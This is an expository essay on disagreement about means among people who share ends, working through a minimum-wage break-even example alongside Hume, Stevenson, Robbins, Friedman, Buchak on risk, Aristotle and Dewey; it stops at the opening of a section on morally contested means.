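# Disagreement about means among people who share ends

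## Ends, means and the claim that disputes about means are easier to settle

People who want the same thing often disagree about how to get it. Two ministers may both want less poverty, for example, while only one of them wants a higher minimum wage. Philosophers and economists call this a disagreement about means, as opposed to a disagreement about ends, in which people want different things. The contrast matters because many writers have expected that evidence would settle disagreements about means, but that hardly anything would settle disagreements about ends.

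### A wage rise and its break-even point

Suppose 1,000 low-paid workers earn 10 dollars an hour each, and a government proposes to raise the legal minimum to 11. Two people judge the proposal by one thing only, the total hourly earnings of those 1,000 workers, which now stand at 10,000 dollars. The optimist expects 3% of the workers to lose their jobs. That leaves 970 people on 11 dollars, a total of 10,670, so the optimist favours the rise. The pessimist expects 15% to lose their jobs, which leaves 850 people and a total of 9,350, and so opposes it. (Both assume that anyone who loses a job earns nothing and that everyone else keeps the same hours.)

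The two will vote differently only if one expects job losses above a break-even share and the other expects them below it. If a share x of the workers lose their jobs, the new total is 1,000 × (1 − x) × 11, which equals the old 10,000 when x is 1/11, or about 9.1%. For a rise from any wage w to a higher wage w′, the break-even share is 1 − w/w′. Whether job losses will be above or below 9.1% is therefore a crux for these two, a claim on which both positions depend, so settling it would change at least one of them. Much else they might argue about is not a crux. Someone who expects no losses and someone who expects 9% have very different pictures of the labour market but would vote the same way, while people who expect 9% and 9.2% would vote differently.

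Richard McKenzie, an economist writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, cites a 1982 review in which a 10% rise in the minimum wage typically cut teenage employment by 1 to 3%. He also cites work on California's 2024 minimum for large fast-food chains, which rose from 16 to 20 dollars and cut the sector's jobs by about 2.7%. Had every worker started on the old minimum, the sector would have had to lose more than 20% of its jobs for total earnings to fall. These figures favour the optimist, though many teenagers already earn more than the minimum, so the loss among workers whose pay the law raised may be larger. McKenzie still thinks the covered workers lose, because employers recoup the cost by trimming benefits and demanding more work, effects that total earnings don't include.

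Neither of the two people can know the loss rate in advance, so each has to spread probability over several possibilities. The general form is

V(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

where V(a) is the value of policy a, the sum runs over every outcome o that might follow, P(o | a) is the probability of that outcome if the government adopts the policy, and U(o) is how good the outcome would be. Suppose both people think that only the 3% and the 15% outcomes are possible. The rise is then worth having, by their shared standard, if the 3% outcome has a probability above roughly 49%. A person who puts it at 50% supports the rise and a person who puts it at 48% opposes it, though they hardly differ about anything. How loudly people disagree over a policy is a poor guide to how far apart their beliefs are.

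The formula also gives the definitions some precision. An end is something a person values for its own sake and not only for what it brings about; a means is an action or policy that a person chooses in the expectation that it will bring about an end. Ends enter through U and beliefs about means through P. People who disagree about means have the same U and different P. People who disagree about ends would go on disagreeing if they agreed on all the facts, because they would still attach different values to the same outcomes. (Whether two people really have the same U is a harder question than it looks, since they may give shared values different weights or fill them in with different content.)

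The minimum wage has also produced disagreement about ends. A teacher of economics writing for the website Econlib, who draws on Thomas Leonard's article *Eugenics and Economics in the Progressive Era*, points out that early twentieth-century supporters and opponents of the policy agreed that it would put people out of work. They disagreed about whether that unemployment was socially useful or harmful, and the title of Leonard's article suggests that some reformers welcomed it for eugenic reasons. Whether a dispute over the minimum wage is about means therefore depends on who is arguing.

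### Hume on what reason can do

The classic statement of the split between P and U comes from the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, he argues that reason alone never moves anyone to act. The prospect of pain or pleasure makes us want or dislike something, that feeling spreads to whatever would cause or prevent it, and reasoning finds out what those causes are. A merchant, for example, adds up an account to learn what sum will pay a debt. If he cared about neither the debt nor anything the money could buy, knowing the total would not move him to act. Hume therefore writes that "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

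Hume's argument for the line is that truth and falsehood belong to things that represent something else, as a belief represents a state of the world. A passion represents nothing, and being angry is no more a picture of something than being thirsty or more than five feet tall. So a passion cannot contradict reason directly. People can call it unreasonable only when it comes with a mistaken judgement, either that the thing they fear or hope for exists or that their chosen means will achieve their end. Where neither mistake is present, Hume writes, it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger.

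Hume's account of how desires are corrected is useful for disputes about means. He says that a person who wants an action only because it leads to something else has a "secondary" desire, which lapses once the person sees that the action will not work. We can test the optimist's desire for the wage rise by asking whether it would survive being convinced that 15% of the workers will lose their jobs. If it would, the optimist also wants the rise for some other reason, perhaps to see employers pay more. Hume oversimplifies the psychology when he says that passions give way "without any opposition", since people do get attached to policies, but his account works well enough for telling a means from an end.

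He also saw why people misjudge which kind of dispute they are in. Calm desires, such as benevolence and the love of life, stir up so little feeling that people mistake them for conclusions of reason. Someone may therefore sincerely report that the facts led them to a policy when a quiet preference was much of the reason.

In *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*, Hume argues that reasons eventually run out. A man exercises to keep his health, and wants health because sickness is painful, but he can give no further reason for hating pain. Hume is much less optimistic about settling questions about means than some of his later admirers have been. He holds that only reason can tell us which actions are useful, but that the matter is often "liable to great controversy", especially in questions of justice. A single just act may do harm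 at first, because the benefit comes only from many people keeping to the general rule, so no one can judge the rule's value from one instance.

One can use the distinction between ends and means without accepting all of Hume's view. A philosopher who thinks a good argument could show that some ends are irrational can still separate the question of what to aim at from the question of what will achieve it.

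### Stevenson on how such disputes run and when they stop

Hume was describing a single mind. The standard account of arguments between people comes from the American philosopher Charles Stevenson's *Facts and Values* (1963), whose opening essay dates from 1941. Two people disagree in belief when their beliefs cannot both be true and neither is content to leave it there, as when doctors differ over the cause of an illness. They disagree in attitude when one favours something that the other opposes or favours less, so that both cannot be satisfied, and neither will let the matter rest. Stevenson's example is two friends who want to have dinner together but cannot agree on the restaurant. An argument over whether most voters will support a new tax is a disagreement in belief, even though it is about attitudes, because the two people arguing may feel the same about the tax.

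People can agree in attitude without agreeing in belief, and vice versa. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* illustrates this with two medical researchers. They may both want to cure a disease but disagree about whether a treatment would cure it. Or they may agree entirely on what two treatments would do for two diseases but disagree about which disease should get the limited money.

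Stevenson's terms do not correspond exactly to ends and means. The optimist and the pessimist disagree in attitude, since one is for the wage rise and the other against it, but only because they disagree in belief about job losses. They have the same attitude towards what the rise is supposed to achieve. A disagreement about ends is a disagreement in attitude that would remain even if both sides agreed in all their beliefs.

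Real arguments usually mix disagreement in belief with disagreement in attitude, and Stevenson thought that attitudes determine which beliefs are relevant. He imagined a union pressing a company for higher wages. The parties disagree in belief about the cost of living and about what the company can afford. Suppose the company points out that wages were far lower fifty years ago. The union will call this irrelevant, even if true. Stevenson explains that this is because the information is unlikely to change anybody's attitude to the present claim. A belief is relevant to the argument only if it might lead one side or the other to feel differently about what is in dispute. In the minimum-wage case, evidence is relevant to the vote only if it might move someone's estimate across the break-even point of 9.1%, so evidence that would move the optimist from 3% to 4% is irrelevant.

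Attitudes also determine when the argument ends. If the company comes to favor the higher wage while still disputing the union's figures on living costs, the union will drop the figures, at least until the next round. If the two sides agree on every fact either has raised and the company still opposes the higher wage, neither will feel that anything has been settled. They may look for more facts, play on each other's emotions, go to arbitration or give up on a peaceful settlement.

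Stevenson's definitions require that at least one party want to change the other's mind. Michael Ridge objects that two people can disagree without knowing of each other's existence. A newer version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* defends Stevenson by distinguishing being in a state of disagreement from the activity of having a disagreement. Two strangers with opposite views of the minimum wage are in a state of disagreement, but only people who argue or have to decide something together need a way to resolve it.

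Stevenson held that science settles arguments about value exactly to the extent that agreement in belief leads to agreement in attitude. Two people might share every belief, make no logical error and overlook nothing, and still disagree in attitude because of differences in temperament, early training or social position. He declined to guess how often this happens. He thought it was a good working rule to assume that it never does, because this leads people to look for the factual differences between them, but he called the assumption "wholly without any proper foundation of probability" as a claim about the world. Yale apparently refused him tenure in the 1940s because he concluded that some ethical disputes may have no rational resolution.

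### The thesis of Robbins and Friedman

Lionel Robbins made a bolder claim in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932). He wrote that a disagreement about ends is a case of "thy blood or mine", or else of live and let live, depending on how much it matters and how strong the opponents are. When the disagreement is about means, "scientific analysis can often help us to resolve our differences". He imagined a committee of Bentham, Buddha, Lenin and the head of the United States Steel Corporation. They would probably never agree on a document about the ethics of usury, but they ought to be able to produce a unanimous report on the effects of state control of the discount rate (the interest rate at which a central bank lends to banks), or a majority report "with Lenin perhaps dissenting". Lenin's dissent would be about the facts, so Robbins's own example allows that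 some disputes about means may go unresolved.

In *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), Milton Friedman went further. He judged that in the Western world of the day, and especially in the United States, differences over economic policy "among disinterested citizens" came mostly from different predictions about what policies would do. He thought the progress of economics could in principle remove such differences, whereas over differences in basic values "men can ultimately only fight". His leading example was the minimum wage. As he described it, everybody wanted a living wage for all, but supporters predicted that the law would reduce poverty and opponents predicted that it would increase it. He said much the same of trade unions, price controls, tariffs and even the choice between socialism and private enterprise.

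Put together, this gives a thesis with three parts:

- Disputes about means yield to evidence.
- Disputes about ends do not.
- Most policy disputes are about means.

People tend to accept the thesis as a whole, but its parts are independent, and Robbins and Friedman, two of its founders, do not support them all equally. Robbins never says that most disputes are about means. He thought that many of the most pressing difficulties came from people whose own aims conflicted: they wanted cheapness as consumers and security as producers, and called for fewer imports along with more trade. He and Friedman also disagreed about which kind of dispute the minimum wage provoked. Robbins considered it elementary economics, amply confirmed by British experience since the First World War, that a wage held above its market level causes unemployment. For him, the open question was whether a society might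 accept that unemployment so that nobody worked for less than a certain rate, and economics could not answer it. Friedman thought people agreed on the end and disputed the effect on jobs.

Friedman says only that evidence can settle disputes about means "in principle". That qualification can make the claim impossible to test, because anyone can say of a dispute that has lasted seventy years that the evidence is not yet in. It is more useful to test whether the evidence people actually get changes their minds. Friedman was more pessimistic about this than his reputation suggests. He wrote that economists can seldom run controlled experiments, so bad hypotheses are "seldom downed for good". He thought the evidence linking money and prices was dramatic, yet said that people denied the link again with every inflation. He also admitted that lay people and experts alike are tempted to bend factual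 conclusions to fit what they already favour.

Robbins's own work gives a reason not to dismiss argument about ends. Economists cannot tell people what to want, but they can show them what they would have to give up to get it. He gives the example of stable prices and stable exchange rates, which a country cannot have together when conditions change at different speeds in different places. Someone who learns this may well drop one of the two. He notes that both goals serve larger aims, so strictly this person has corrected a view about means. But most of the ends people cite in politics are intermediate aims like these, so evidence may bear on much of the apparent conflict over ends.

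Values can also enter disputes about means. *Ethics and the Science of Economics* (2011) argues that Robbins's analysis of means and ends is less neutral than it seems, because it sets the ends aside and concentrates on minimising cost. The minimum-wage example shows how this can happen. On the optimist's forecast, 970 workers gain a dollar an hour and 30 lose ten, a net gain of $670 an hour. Calling that an improvement means weighing some people's gains against other people's losses, and Robbins himself insisted that no science can compare the satisfactions of different people. The optimist and the pessimist can leave the matter to evidence only because both already accept the workers' total earnings as the right measure.

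Friedman's claim that most policy disputes concern means is, by his own account, a factual statement "to be accepted or rejected on the basis of empirical evidence", and surveys and experiments have since given reason to doubt it. If it is false, disputes about means are still easier to settle, but that is of little use to politics. If it is true and evidence still fails to change people's minds, knowing that they share an end is less reassuring than Friedman hoped.

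### What is at stake in metaethics

Moral realists use a version of the same thesis in metaethics, the part of philosophy that asks what moral claims mean and whether any of them are true. Realists hold that there are moral truths which do not depend on what anyone thinks, so they need to explain why people have not converged on these truths. They often answer that people have different beliefs about non-moral facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) reports that Richard Boyd stresses this source of moral disputes, and that a standard example is the death penalty, where people may differ only because they expect it to have different effects. David Brink adds that many people have not thought systematically enough about their moral views. On the realists' account, a great many moral disputes resemble the one over the wage rise, where both people hold the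 same moral view and one of them is wrong about jobs. Such disputes count no more against realism than disputes in medicine do.

Opponents of realism point to radical disagreement, which would survive even if everyone were informed, unbiased and reasoning well. Richard Brandt, who studied the Hopi people in the 1950s, found differences in basic moral attitudes between them and white Americans that he could not trace to different factual beliefs. John Doris, Alexandra Plakias and Stephen Stich tentatively offer another example, that white people in the American South accept violent responses to insult more than white people in the North do. Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett attribute this difference to a "culture of honor" that settlers brought from herding societies. A realist can answer, with Brink, that Southerners and Northerners might agree after enough reflection. Philosophers have no settled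 list of what counts as a shortcoming in moral thinking, so no one can say with confidence how much disagreement is radical.

Smyth (2019), in *Moral disagreement and non-moral ignorance*, doubts that realists can adequately explain moral disagreement by appealing to factual mistakes. Because nobody knows what ideal reasoners would believe, Smyth considers actual people. Most realists today firmly believe that race and sex make no difference to a person's moral standing, but whole societies have believed otherwise. Realists cannot just say that ignorance and bias distort moral belief in general, since that would cast doubt on their own convictions too. They have to explain why the others were misled and they were not, and Smyth argues that non-moral ignorance will almost always fail to explain this in the cases that matter most.

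Both camps can accept that many moral quarrels start from different beliefs about the facts. They disagree about the rest, and how few of those there must be depends on what someone is trying to argue. Friedman could accept a fair number of disputes about ends, as long as they were a minority. Some arguments against realism require only that radical disagreement be possible, even if every actual quarrel has involved a mistake.

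## What it takes for two people to share an end

The optimist and the pessimist share an end in a strict sense, because both judge the wage rise by total earnings alone. People who say they want the same thing rarely agree this closely. More often they agree on a list of values, such as fairness and freedom, which leaves much undecided.

In *Disagreement and Contemporary Political Philosophy*, Michael Hannon doubts the common view that political opponents differ in their fundamental values. He quotes Aaron Ancell's *Public Unreason*: "Almost no one genuinely hates freedom or has no concern for equality." Hannon finds it more plausible that people hold the same values and disagree about which should give way when two conflict. They may also agree on a value in the abstract but interpret it differently.

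William Jacoby (2014), in *Is There a Culture War?*, examined how Americans ranked seven values, including freedom, equality, social order and patriotism, in a 2006 survey. The rankings varied enormously and divided along political lines. Jacoby concludes that the American public has no consensus on fundamental principles. Hannon could accept the data, since a person who ranks patriotism last of seven may still care about it. But the data also show that sharing a list of values settles little, because most political choices favor some values on the list over others.

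Hannon does not think that priorities and interpretations explain all disagreement. People also dispute facts for which the evidence is clear, and they are more confident in their opinions than hard trade-offs would justify. He reports growing evidence that party loyalty explains much of this.

### Weight and specification

Suppose the optimist and the pessimist settle their factual dispute and both now expect 5% of the workers to lose their jobs. Then 950 workers gain a dollar an hour and 50 lose ten dollars an hour. Total hourly earnings increase from 10,000 dollars to 10,450, and anyone who counts every dollar alike supports the rise. But a person may think a dollar lost by a displaced worker matters more than a dollar gained by someone who keeps a job. If it matters k times as much, this person compares a gain of 950 with a loss of 500k, and opposes the rise when k is above 1.9. The number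 k is a weight, which is how much one value counts against another when people cannot fully have both.

A difference in weight can go unnoticed for a long time. For someone with a weight of k, the break-even share of job losses is 1/(1 + 10k), compared with 1/11 when every dollar counted alike. That is about 4.8% for a weight of 2 and 3.2% for a weight of 3. If only 3% of the workers lose their jobs, people with weights of 1, 2 and 3 all support the rise and may believe they want exactly the same thing. At 5%, only the person with a weight of 1 still supports it.

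A weight may rest on beliefs about facts. One person may set k at 2 because she thinks that workers who lose a job fall behind on the rent and take months to find another. Evidence about what happens to displaced workers could change her mind. Another may set k at 2 because he thinks that the worst-off have a stronger claim, whatever the figures show. Philosophers also disagree about how many weights rest on facts. As Hannon explains, value monists hold that all values reduce to a common measure, such as pleasure, while value pluralists deny it. For a monist about pleasure, the right value of k depends on how much pleasure each dollar brings, so a disagreement over weights is a disagreement about facts. A pluralist has no common measure to appeal to.

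People can also agree on a value and its importance but specify it differently, giving it different concrete content. Suppose two ministers both want less poverty, and both draw the poverty line at earnings of 10.50 dollars an hour. They agree that if the minimum wage rises, 950 of the 1,000 workers now earning 50 cents less than that will reach the line, and the other 50 will earn nothing. One minister measures poverty by the number of workers below the line, which falls from 1,000 to 50. The other measures it by the workers' total shortfall, which grows from 500 dollars an hour to 525. The ministers agree on every fact, yet each can truthfully say that the other's preferred policy would leave poverty worse than the alternative.

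Pavel Dufek (2018), in *Democracy as Intellectual Taste?*, finds the same thing among theorists of democracy. Nearly all of them accept equal individual freedom as a basic value, but those who favour citizen participation and those who favour constitutional limits on government mean quite different things by it. They also disagree on narrower questions, such as which way of making decisions best preserves equality. Some prefer a lottery among the options to majority voting, and others want to require more than a simple majority because they fear bad laws more than missed opportunities. Dufek argues that the more definite a conception of freedom or equality becomes, the more useful it is in practice, but the fewer people it convinces who don't already share its assumptions. Theorists may be more divided than ordinary citizens because their work is to define concepts. But politicians face the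 same trade-off, which is one reason they put "ending poverty" in a manifesto without saying how they will measure poverty.

### Whose good counts, and when

The optimist and the pessimist count only the earnings of 1,000 workers. But the extra 450 dollars an hour has to come from somewhere, perhaps from customers through higher prices. Someone who counts customers' dollars equally with workers' sees at best a transfer from one group to another. People can also use the same words for different ends. Two parents who each want "my child" to get the last place at a school do not share an end, and no evidence about the school will resolve their disagreement.

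*Fundamental Value Differences Are Not That Fundamental* (2018), an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, uses foreign aid to distinguish disagreements about facts from disagreements about whom to help. Two people may both want to help poor countries, but one thinks aid works and the other thinks it props up corrupt governments. A third thinks a country should look after its own citizens. The first two disagree about means, while the third appears to have a different end. The essay argues, however, that such differences come in degrees. Hardly any self-described cosmopolitan wants the American government to spend most of the budget of Medicaid, its health insurance for the poor, on clinics in Africa, and some nationalists were happy for it to send help to Japan after the 2011 tsunami.

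If that is right, the scope of an end, meaning whose welfare it covers, is often one more question of weight. Suppose a programme costs taxpayers 1 million dollars and does 3 million dollars' worth of good abroad. Anyone who gives foreigners more than a third of the weight of fellow citizens will favour it. Someone who gives foreigners a weight of 0.3 will vote against it and someone who gives them 0.4 will vote for it, though their weights are closer to each other than to the strict nationalist's 0 or the strict cosmopolitan's 1.

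People can agree about what someone should do without sharing that person's end. In *The Pragmatics of Normative Disagreement*, Stephen Finlay (2014) imagines a captive, Angie, whose kidnapper, Sadie, forces her to play Russian roulette with one of two revolvers. One gun holds a single round and the other holds three, so Angie concludes that she ought to use the first. Bertie, a fellow captive, knows that five people have already fired that gun and lived, and that nobody spun the cylinder between shots. The next shot will therefore kill, so he tells her to use the other gun. Sadie knows this too, but tells Angie that she was right the first time. Bertie shares Angie's end but disagrees with her about the means, while Sadie agrees about the means, at least in words, because she does not want Angie to survive.

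People may also give different weights to the same good at different times. Suppose the wage rise brings workers an extra 450 dollars an hour this year, but discourages training and so costs them 600 an hour in ten years' time. Leaving aside the years in between, someone who discounts the future at 2% a year values the later loss at about 492 dollars today and opposes the rise. Someone who discounts at 4% values it at about 405 and supports the rise. The gain and the discounted loss are equal at a rate of roughly 2.9%. Here too, part of the difference may be factual. A person who discounts because workers in ten years will probably be richer can learn that they won't be, but that discovery gives no reason to change rates to a person who simply cares less about later years.

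According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason*, some theories of rational choice hold that a rational person serves her present aims, and others that she should count all the aims she expects to have over her life. The second view raises a question that the encyclopedia traces to Derek Parfit. If a person's future desires should count now, although she does not yet have them, why shouldn't other people's desires count as well? Someone who finds this comparison persuasive will treat whose desires count and when they count as the same problem.

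### Attitude to risk

Two officials must choose between two policies. One will certainly save 100 people. The other has an even chance of saving 220 and an even chance of saving nobody. The officials agree about these numbers and value each life saved equally. By the ordinary formula, expected value, the second policy is worth 0.5 × 220 = 110 lives, so an official who follows the formula will choose it.

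The philosopher Lara Buchak, in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, defends a rule that permits the other choice. To value a gamble with two outcomes, start with the worse one and add the possible improvement, multiplied by a function of the probability of getting it:

value = u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)]

Here u is how good an outcome is, p is the probability of the better one, and r is the person's risk function. r(p) is 0 when p is 0 and 1 when p is 1, and it never falls as p rises. If r(p) = p, the rule is the ordinary formula. If r(p) = p², the gamble is worth 0 + 0.25 × 220 = 55, and the official takes the certain 100. This official would choose the gamble only if it offered more than 400 lives, while a colleague who uses the ordinary formula would need more than 200. Squaring the probability is equivalent to valuing the gamble at the average of the worse result from two independent tries.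 The worse result is 220 only if both tries succeed, which happens a quarter of the time.

With more outcomes, the rule starts from the worst one and adds each possible gain in turn. Buchak's example is a gamble that pays 1 dollar with probability ½, 2 dollars with probability ¼ and 4 dollars with probability ¼. The player is sure of 1 dollar, with a ½ chance of at least one more and a ¼ chance of two more on top of that. If each dollar is worth the same, the ordinary value is 1 + ½ + ½ = 2. Squaring the probabilities gives 1 + ¼ + ⅛, or about 1.38.

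Economists have usually explained caution by supposing that each extra unit of a good is worth less than the one before. Buchak thinks this fails to distinguish two kinds of people. Alice and Bob both prefer a sure 50 dollars to a coin flip between 0 and 100. Alice needs exactly 50 dollars for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy the second 50 dollars as much as the first, but doesn't want to risk ending up with nothing. When the good is lives, Alice's reason is hard to accept, because it means that the 200th person saved matters less than the 20th.

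There is also evidence that Alice's reason cannot explain how people choose. The economist Maurice Allais asked people to choose between a 10% chance of 5 million dollars and an 11% chance of 1 million, and most prefer the chance of 5 million. Most also prefer a certain 1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of 1 million, a 10% chance of 5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. No assignment of utilities to the three amounts makes both choices maximise expected utility, because the first requires 0.1u(5m) + 0.01u(0) to be greater than 0.11u(1m) and the second requires it to be smaller. Buchak's rule allows both. If the utilities of nothing, 1 million and 5 million are 0, 1 and 2, and r(p) = p², the 10% chance of 5 million scores 0.02 and the 11% chance of 1 million scores 0.0121, while the certain million scores 1 and the gamble scores 0.9901.

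Matthew Rabin found a related problem with small bets. If someone would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 however rich she was, the orthodox explanation implies that she would also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, which hardly anyone would do.

None of this proves that such choices are rational. Defenders of the ordinary formula can say that most people make a mistake in Allais's problem. They can also redescribe the outcomes, a strategy that *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014) discusses. For example, getting nothing after passing up a certain million may be worse than just getting nothing. The same post raises the worry that, with any departure from expected utility, a person's preferences among acts will no longer match her own estimates of their value.

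If Buchak is right that both officials are rational, it is unclear whether they share an end. She holds that the risk function measures how a person "structures the realization of his aims", and that it represents neither a belief nor a desire. Two people with identical aims may structure that realization differently. On this view the officials disagree about means, although they agree about every outcome and every probability, so evidence could not resolve their disagreement.

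*What is Risk Aversion?* (2016) argues against Buchak that attitudes to risk are a special kind of desire. She characterises a desire as an attitude that we try to make the world fit, and Bob, who dislikes risk, does this when he refuses bets and hedges the ones he has. The paper therefore extends the utility function to cover chances as well as outcomes, so that a person can have desires about how chances are spread. It also notes that a gambler who is indifferent to risk in the casino may be very cautious about his health. This is easy to explain if risk attitudes are desires concerning particular goods, and harder to explain if each person has one general risk function. On this account, the two officials have different ends.

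If a disagreement about ends is one that would remain even if both sides agreed on all the facts, then whether the officials disagree about ends depends on which facts we include. If the facts include how the gamble will turn out, their disagreement disappears, since both would gamble if they knew it would succeed and both would take the certain 100 if they knew it would fail. The disagreement remains if we include only what anyone can know before choosing, so in practice it behaves like a disagreement about ends. It does shrink when similar choices come up often. If the officials faced about forty independent choices of this kind and judged them as a package, the cautious one would prefer to gamble every time, because good and bad luck would largely cancel out.

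How much two people must share for facts to settle their disagreement therefore depends on how uncertain they are. If they know what each policy will bring about, they need only rank the outcomes in the same order. If they know only the probabilities, they must also agree on how much better one outcome is than another. Both officials prefer saving 220 lives to saving 100, and saving 100 to saving none, but they could still disagree about the gamble if one of them valued each additional life saved less than the one before. If Buchak is right, they must also have the same attitude to risk.

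Two people can share an end without agreeing about outcomes that are not at stake. *Fundamental Value Differences Are Not That Fundamental* describes how its author and a former girlfriend held nearly identical views on every political and social question. They debated perhaps a dozen times whether it is good to create extra happy people, and got no closer to agreeing. They could still share an end in a debate about wages.

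### Parts of an end and causes of it

So far an end has looked like something a person either has or lacks before looking for ways to achieve it. Aristotle seems to agree when he writes that we deliberate about means and not ends. He says a doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal, nor an orator about whether to persuade.

David Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, argues that Aristotle's phrase for means, literally "things toward the end", covers two relations. A drug is a means of relieving pain because it causes the relief, which is distinct from the drug. Friendship is "toward" a good life because having friends is part of living one. If we can deliberate about such parts, we can deliberate about what the end is.

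In the wage case, two people may agree that workers should live well and that the rise will put 50 of them out of work. One thinks a job contributes to a good life only by bringing in money, while the other thinks having work is itself part of living well. Suppose the government takes about 53 cents an hour from each of the 950 workers who gain and gives the 50 displaced workers the 10 dollars an hour they used to earn. The 950 are still better off than before, and nobody has lost any income, so the first person no longer has an objection. The second still thinks the 50 have lost something important, and a study of their bank balances would not change that view.

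Daniela Cammack (2013) rejects Wiggins's reading in *Aristotle's Denial of Deliberation about Ends*, arguing that Aristotle meant it when he wrote that we do not deliberate about ends. On this view, his word for deliberation covers only practical matters within a person's power, and he thought our ends come from nature, not individual choice. He still thought reason could examine ends, but he used other verbs for this, such as "search for" and "define". Cammack also objects that if working out what counts as the end is itself a choice of means, the distinction between ends and means disappears. Anthony Crifasi (1998), in *Are Ends Subject to Deliberation in Aristotle's Nicomachean Ethics?*, argues that if the virtues are all parts of the ultimate end, no higher end can settle conflicts between them, and prefers a reading that avoids this problem.

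Cammack's objection about the collapsing distinction matters whatever Aristotle believed. Almost everyone wants people to live well. If every dispute about what living well consists of were a dispute about means to it, nearly all moral disagreement would be about means. Friedman's thesis would then be true but useless, since evidence could not settle most of these disputes. For a shared end to help two people resolve a disagreement, they must agree on its parts closely enough to tell which available outcome achieves it better.

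### Ends that take shape along the way

People often have not worked out their ends this precisely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, our basic aims are often rather inchoate. Someone may want to succeed at work and be loyal to her friends without being clear about what either requires. Until she makes these aims more precise, she cannot rank outcomes by them, so the function U in the formula does not yet exist. Two people who both want less poverty but have never thought about how to measure it may neither share an end nor disagree about one.

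Henry Richardson's *Specifying ends* (1994), a chapter of a book on practical reasoning, treats making an end more precise as a distinct kind of reasoning. It differs from searching for causes, and also from deducing a decision from a rule, because the ends and norms we start with are not strict universal laws that cover every possible act. Richardson's dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, had already raised the worry that people could specify an end however they liked. Its answer starts from the fact that a person's other ends bear on how best to specify this one and may conflict with it.

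The two measures of poverty show how this can work. A minister who counts the people below the poverty line may come to see that a government could lower that count by taking money from the poorest and lifting those just below the line over it. This is a reason to change the measure, even without any new fact about wages, but only for a minister who already cares about the poorest. Richardson believes ends can be determined rationally, and suggests how his account might extend to deliberation between people. The extension is harder, because two people who each specify "less poverty" to fit their other ends may end up further apart than they began.

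The American philosopher John Dewey went further in his *Theory of Valuation* (1939). He thought that people form and revise their ends while they examine the means. What guides action is an "end in view", a plan for dealing with some present difficulty, and finding out what the plan would involve can change a person's mind about whether it is worth having. Dewey illustrated this with Charles Lamb's comic tale about the origin of roast pork. Some villagers discover the taste when a house burns down with pigs inside, and afterwards burn down a house whenever they want pork. If the value of an end had nothing to do with the means, Dewey argued, there would be nothing absurd about this. He also held that the care people take over the means shows how much they value an end better than their praise of it does. (He had made a similar point about ends and means against Leon Trotsky the year before.)

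A follower of Hume can reply that the villagers' ends never change. They want pork and they want houses, and they merely notice that getting one means losing the other, much as Robbins's country learns that it cannot keep both prices and exchange rates stable. The reply works for the villagers but is less convincing for someone who takes a job for the money, comes to care about doing it well, and later turns down better pay elsewhere. She has acquired an end she did not have when she took the job. If Dewey is right about cases like hers, people who disagree about means for long enough may come to disagree about ends, because each side becomes attached to what its own method achieves.

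### Asking what would change someone's mind

A practical way to find out whether two people share an end is to ask each of them whether they would change their mind if a stated fact were true. Researchers have asked such conditional questions in surveys. Under Hume's test for a secondary desire, we would ask the optimist whether the rise would still appeal if 15% of the workers lost their jobs. The matching question for the pessimist is whether they would still oppose it if only 3% did. If both say they would switch, that is evidence that they disagree about means.

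The question is more informative if one asks it at several values. Someone with a weight of 1 and someone with a weight of 2 both support the rise at 3% and oppose it at 15%, so they give the same answers to the two questions above. Their answers differ only at figures between 4.8% and 9.1%. We can also calculate a person's weight from the point at which she switches. If she would switch at 4%, then 0.96 = 10k × 0.04, which makes k equal to 2.4. But this works only if earnings are all she cares about, because someone who wants to protect small shops, and expects them to start closing when job losses reach 4%, would switch at the same point.

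A "no" is ambiguous as well. People who firmly believe a claim is false find it hard to accept it for the sake of argument, and may answer as if it were still in doubt. They may also be thinking of effects the questioner has not mentioned. Someone who would still oppose the rise if nobody lost a job may, like McKenzie, expect employers to trim benefits. The questioner should therefore ask what other effects the person expects before concluding that they have different ends. The person may also object to the means itself, for example because they oppose the government setting wages at all.

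Conditional questions also miss attitudes to risk almost completely, because supplying a fact removes the uncertainty that divides the two officials. Asked what they would do if they knew the gamble would succeed, both choose the gamble, and they appear to agree. To find the difference, the questioner would have to ask how likely success must be before each of them would gamble. The official who uses the ordinary formula would gamble above about 45%, and the one who squares probabilities above about 67%.

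Finally, people may not know how they would respond. *Fundamental Value Differences Are Not That Fundamental* argues that most people have no consistent principles, and that they extract a principle from a jumble of particular opinions and then apply it weakly. One man looks after his wife, gives a little to charity in Africa, and concludes that we should help everyone equally. Another does the same and concludes that we should put those closest to us first. If asked whether they would support foreign aid they knew to be effective, the first might say yes and the second no, although they behave identically. The essay also notes that American liberals and conservatives have both changed their minds about immigration within a decade or so, mostly because it was convenient. A person's answer to a conditional question is therefore better evidence when they have something to lose by giving it,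 for instance when they have named in advance the figure that would change their vote and others will remember it.

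## When the choice of means is itself a moral question

Many means are things that some people do to others, and a person may think it wrong to do them however well they work. Robbins and Friedman instead treated means as tools, so that once people agree on the end, they only have to find out which tool works best.

### A lie that would work

Suppose two ministers want the 1,000 workers' total hourly earnings to go up. Both accept the optimist's forecast that the wage rise will put 3% of the workers out of work but still add 670 dollars to the total. Parliament will reject the rise unless the government publishes a forecast that nobody will lose a job. Both ministers know that this forecast is false and are certain that nobody will ever find out. One would publish it, but the other refuses because she thinks it is wrong for a government to lie to the people it governs.

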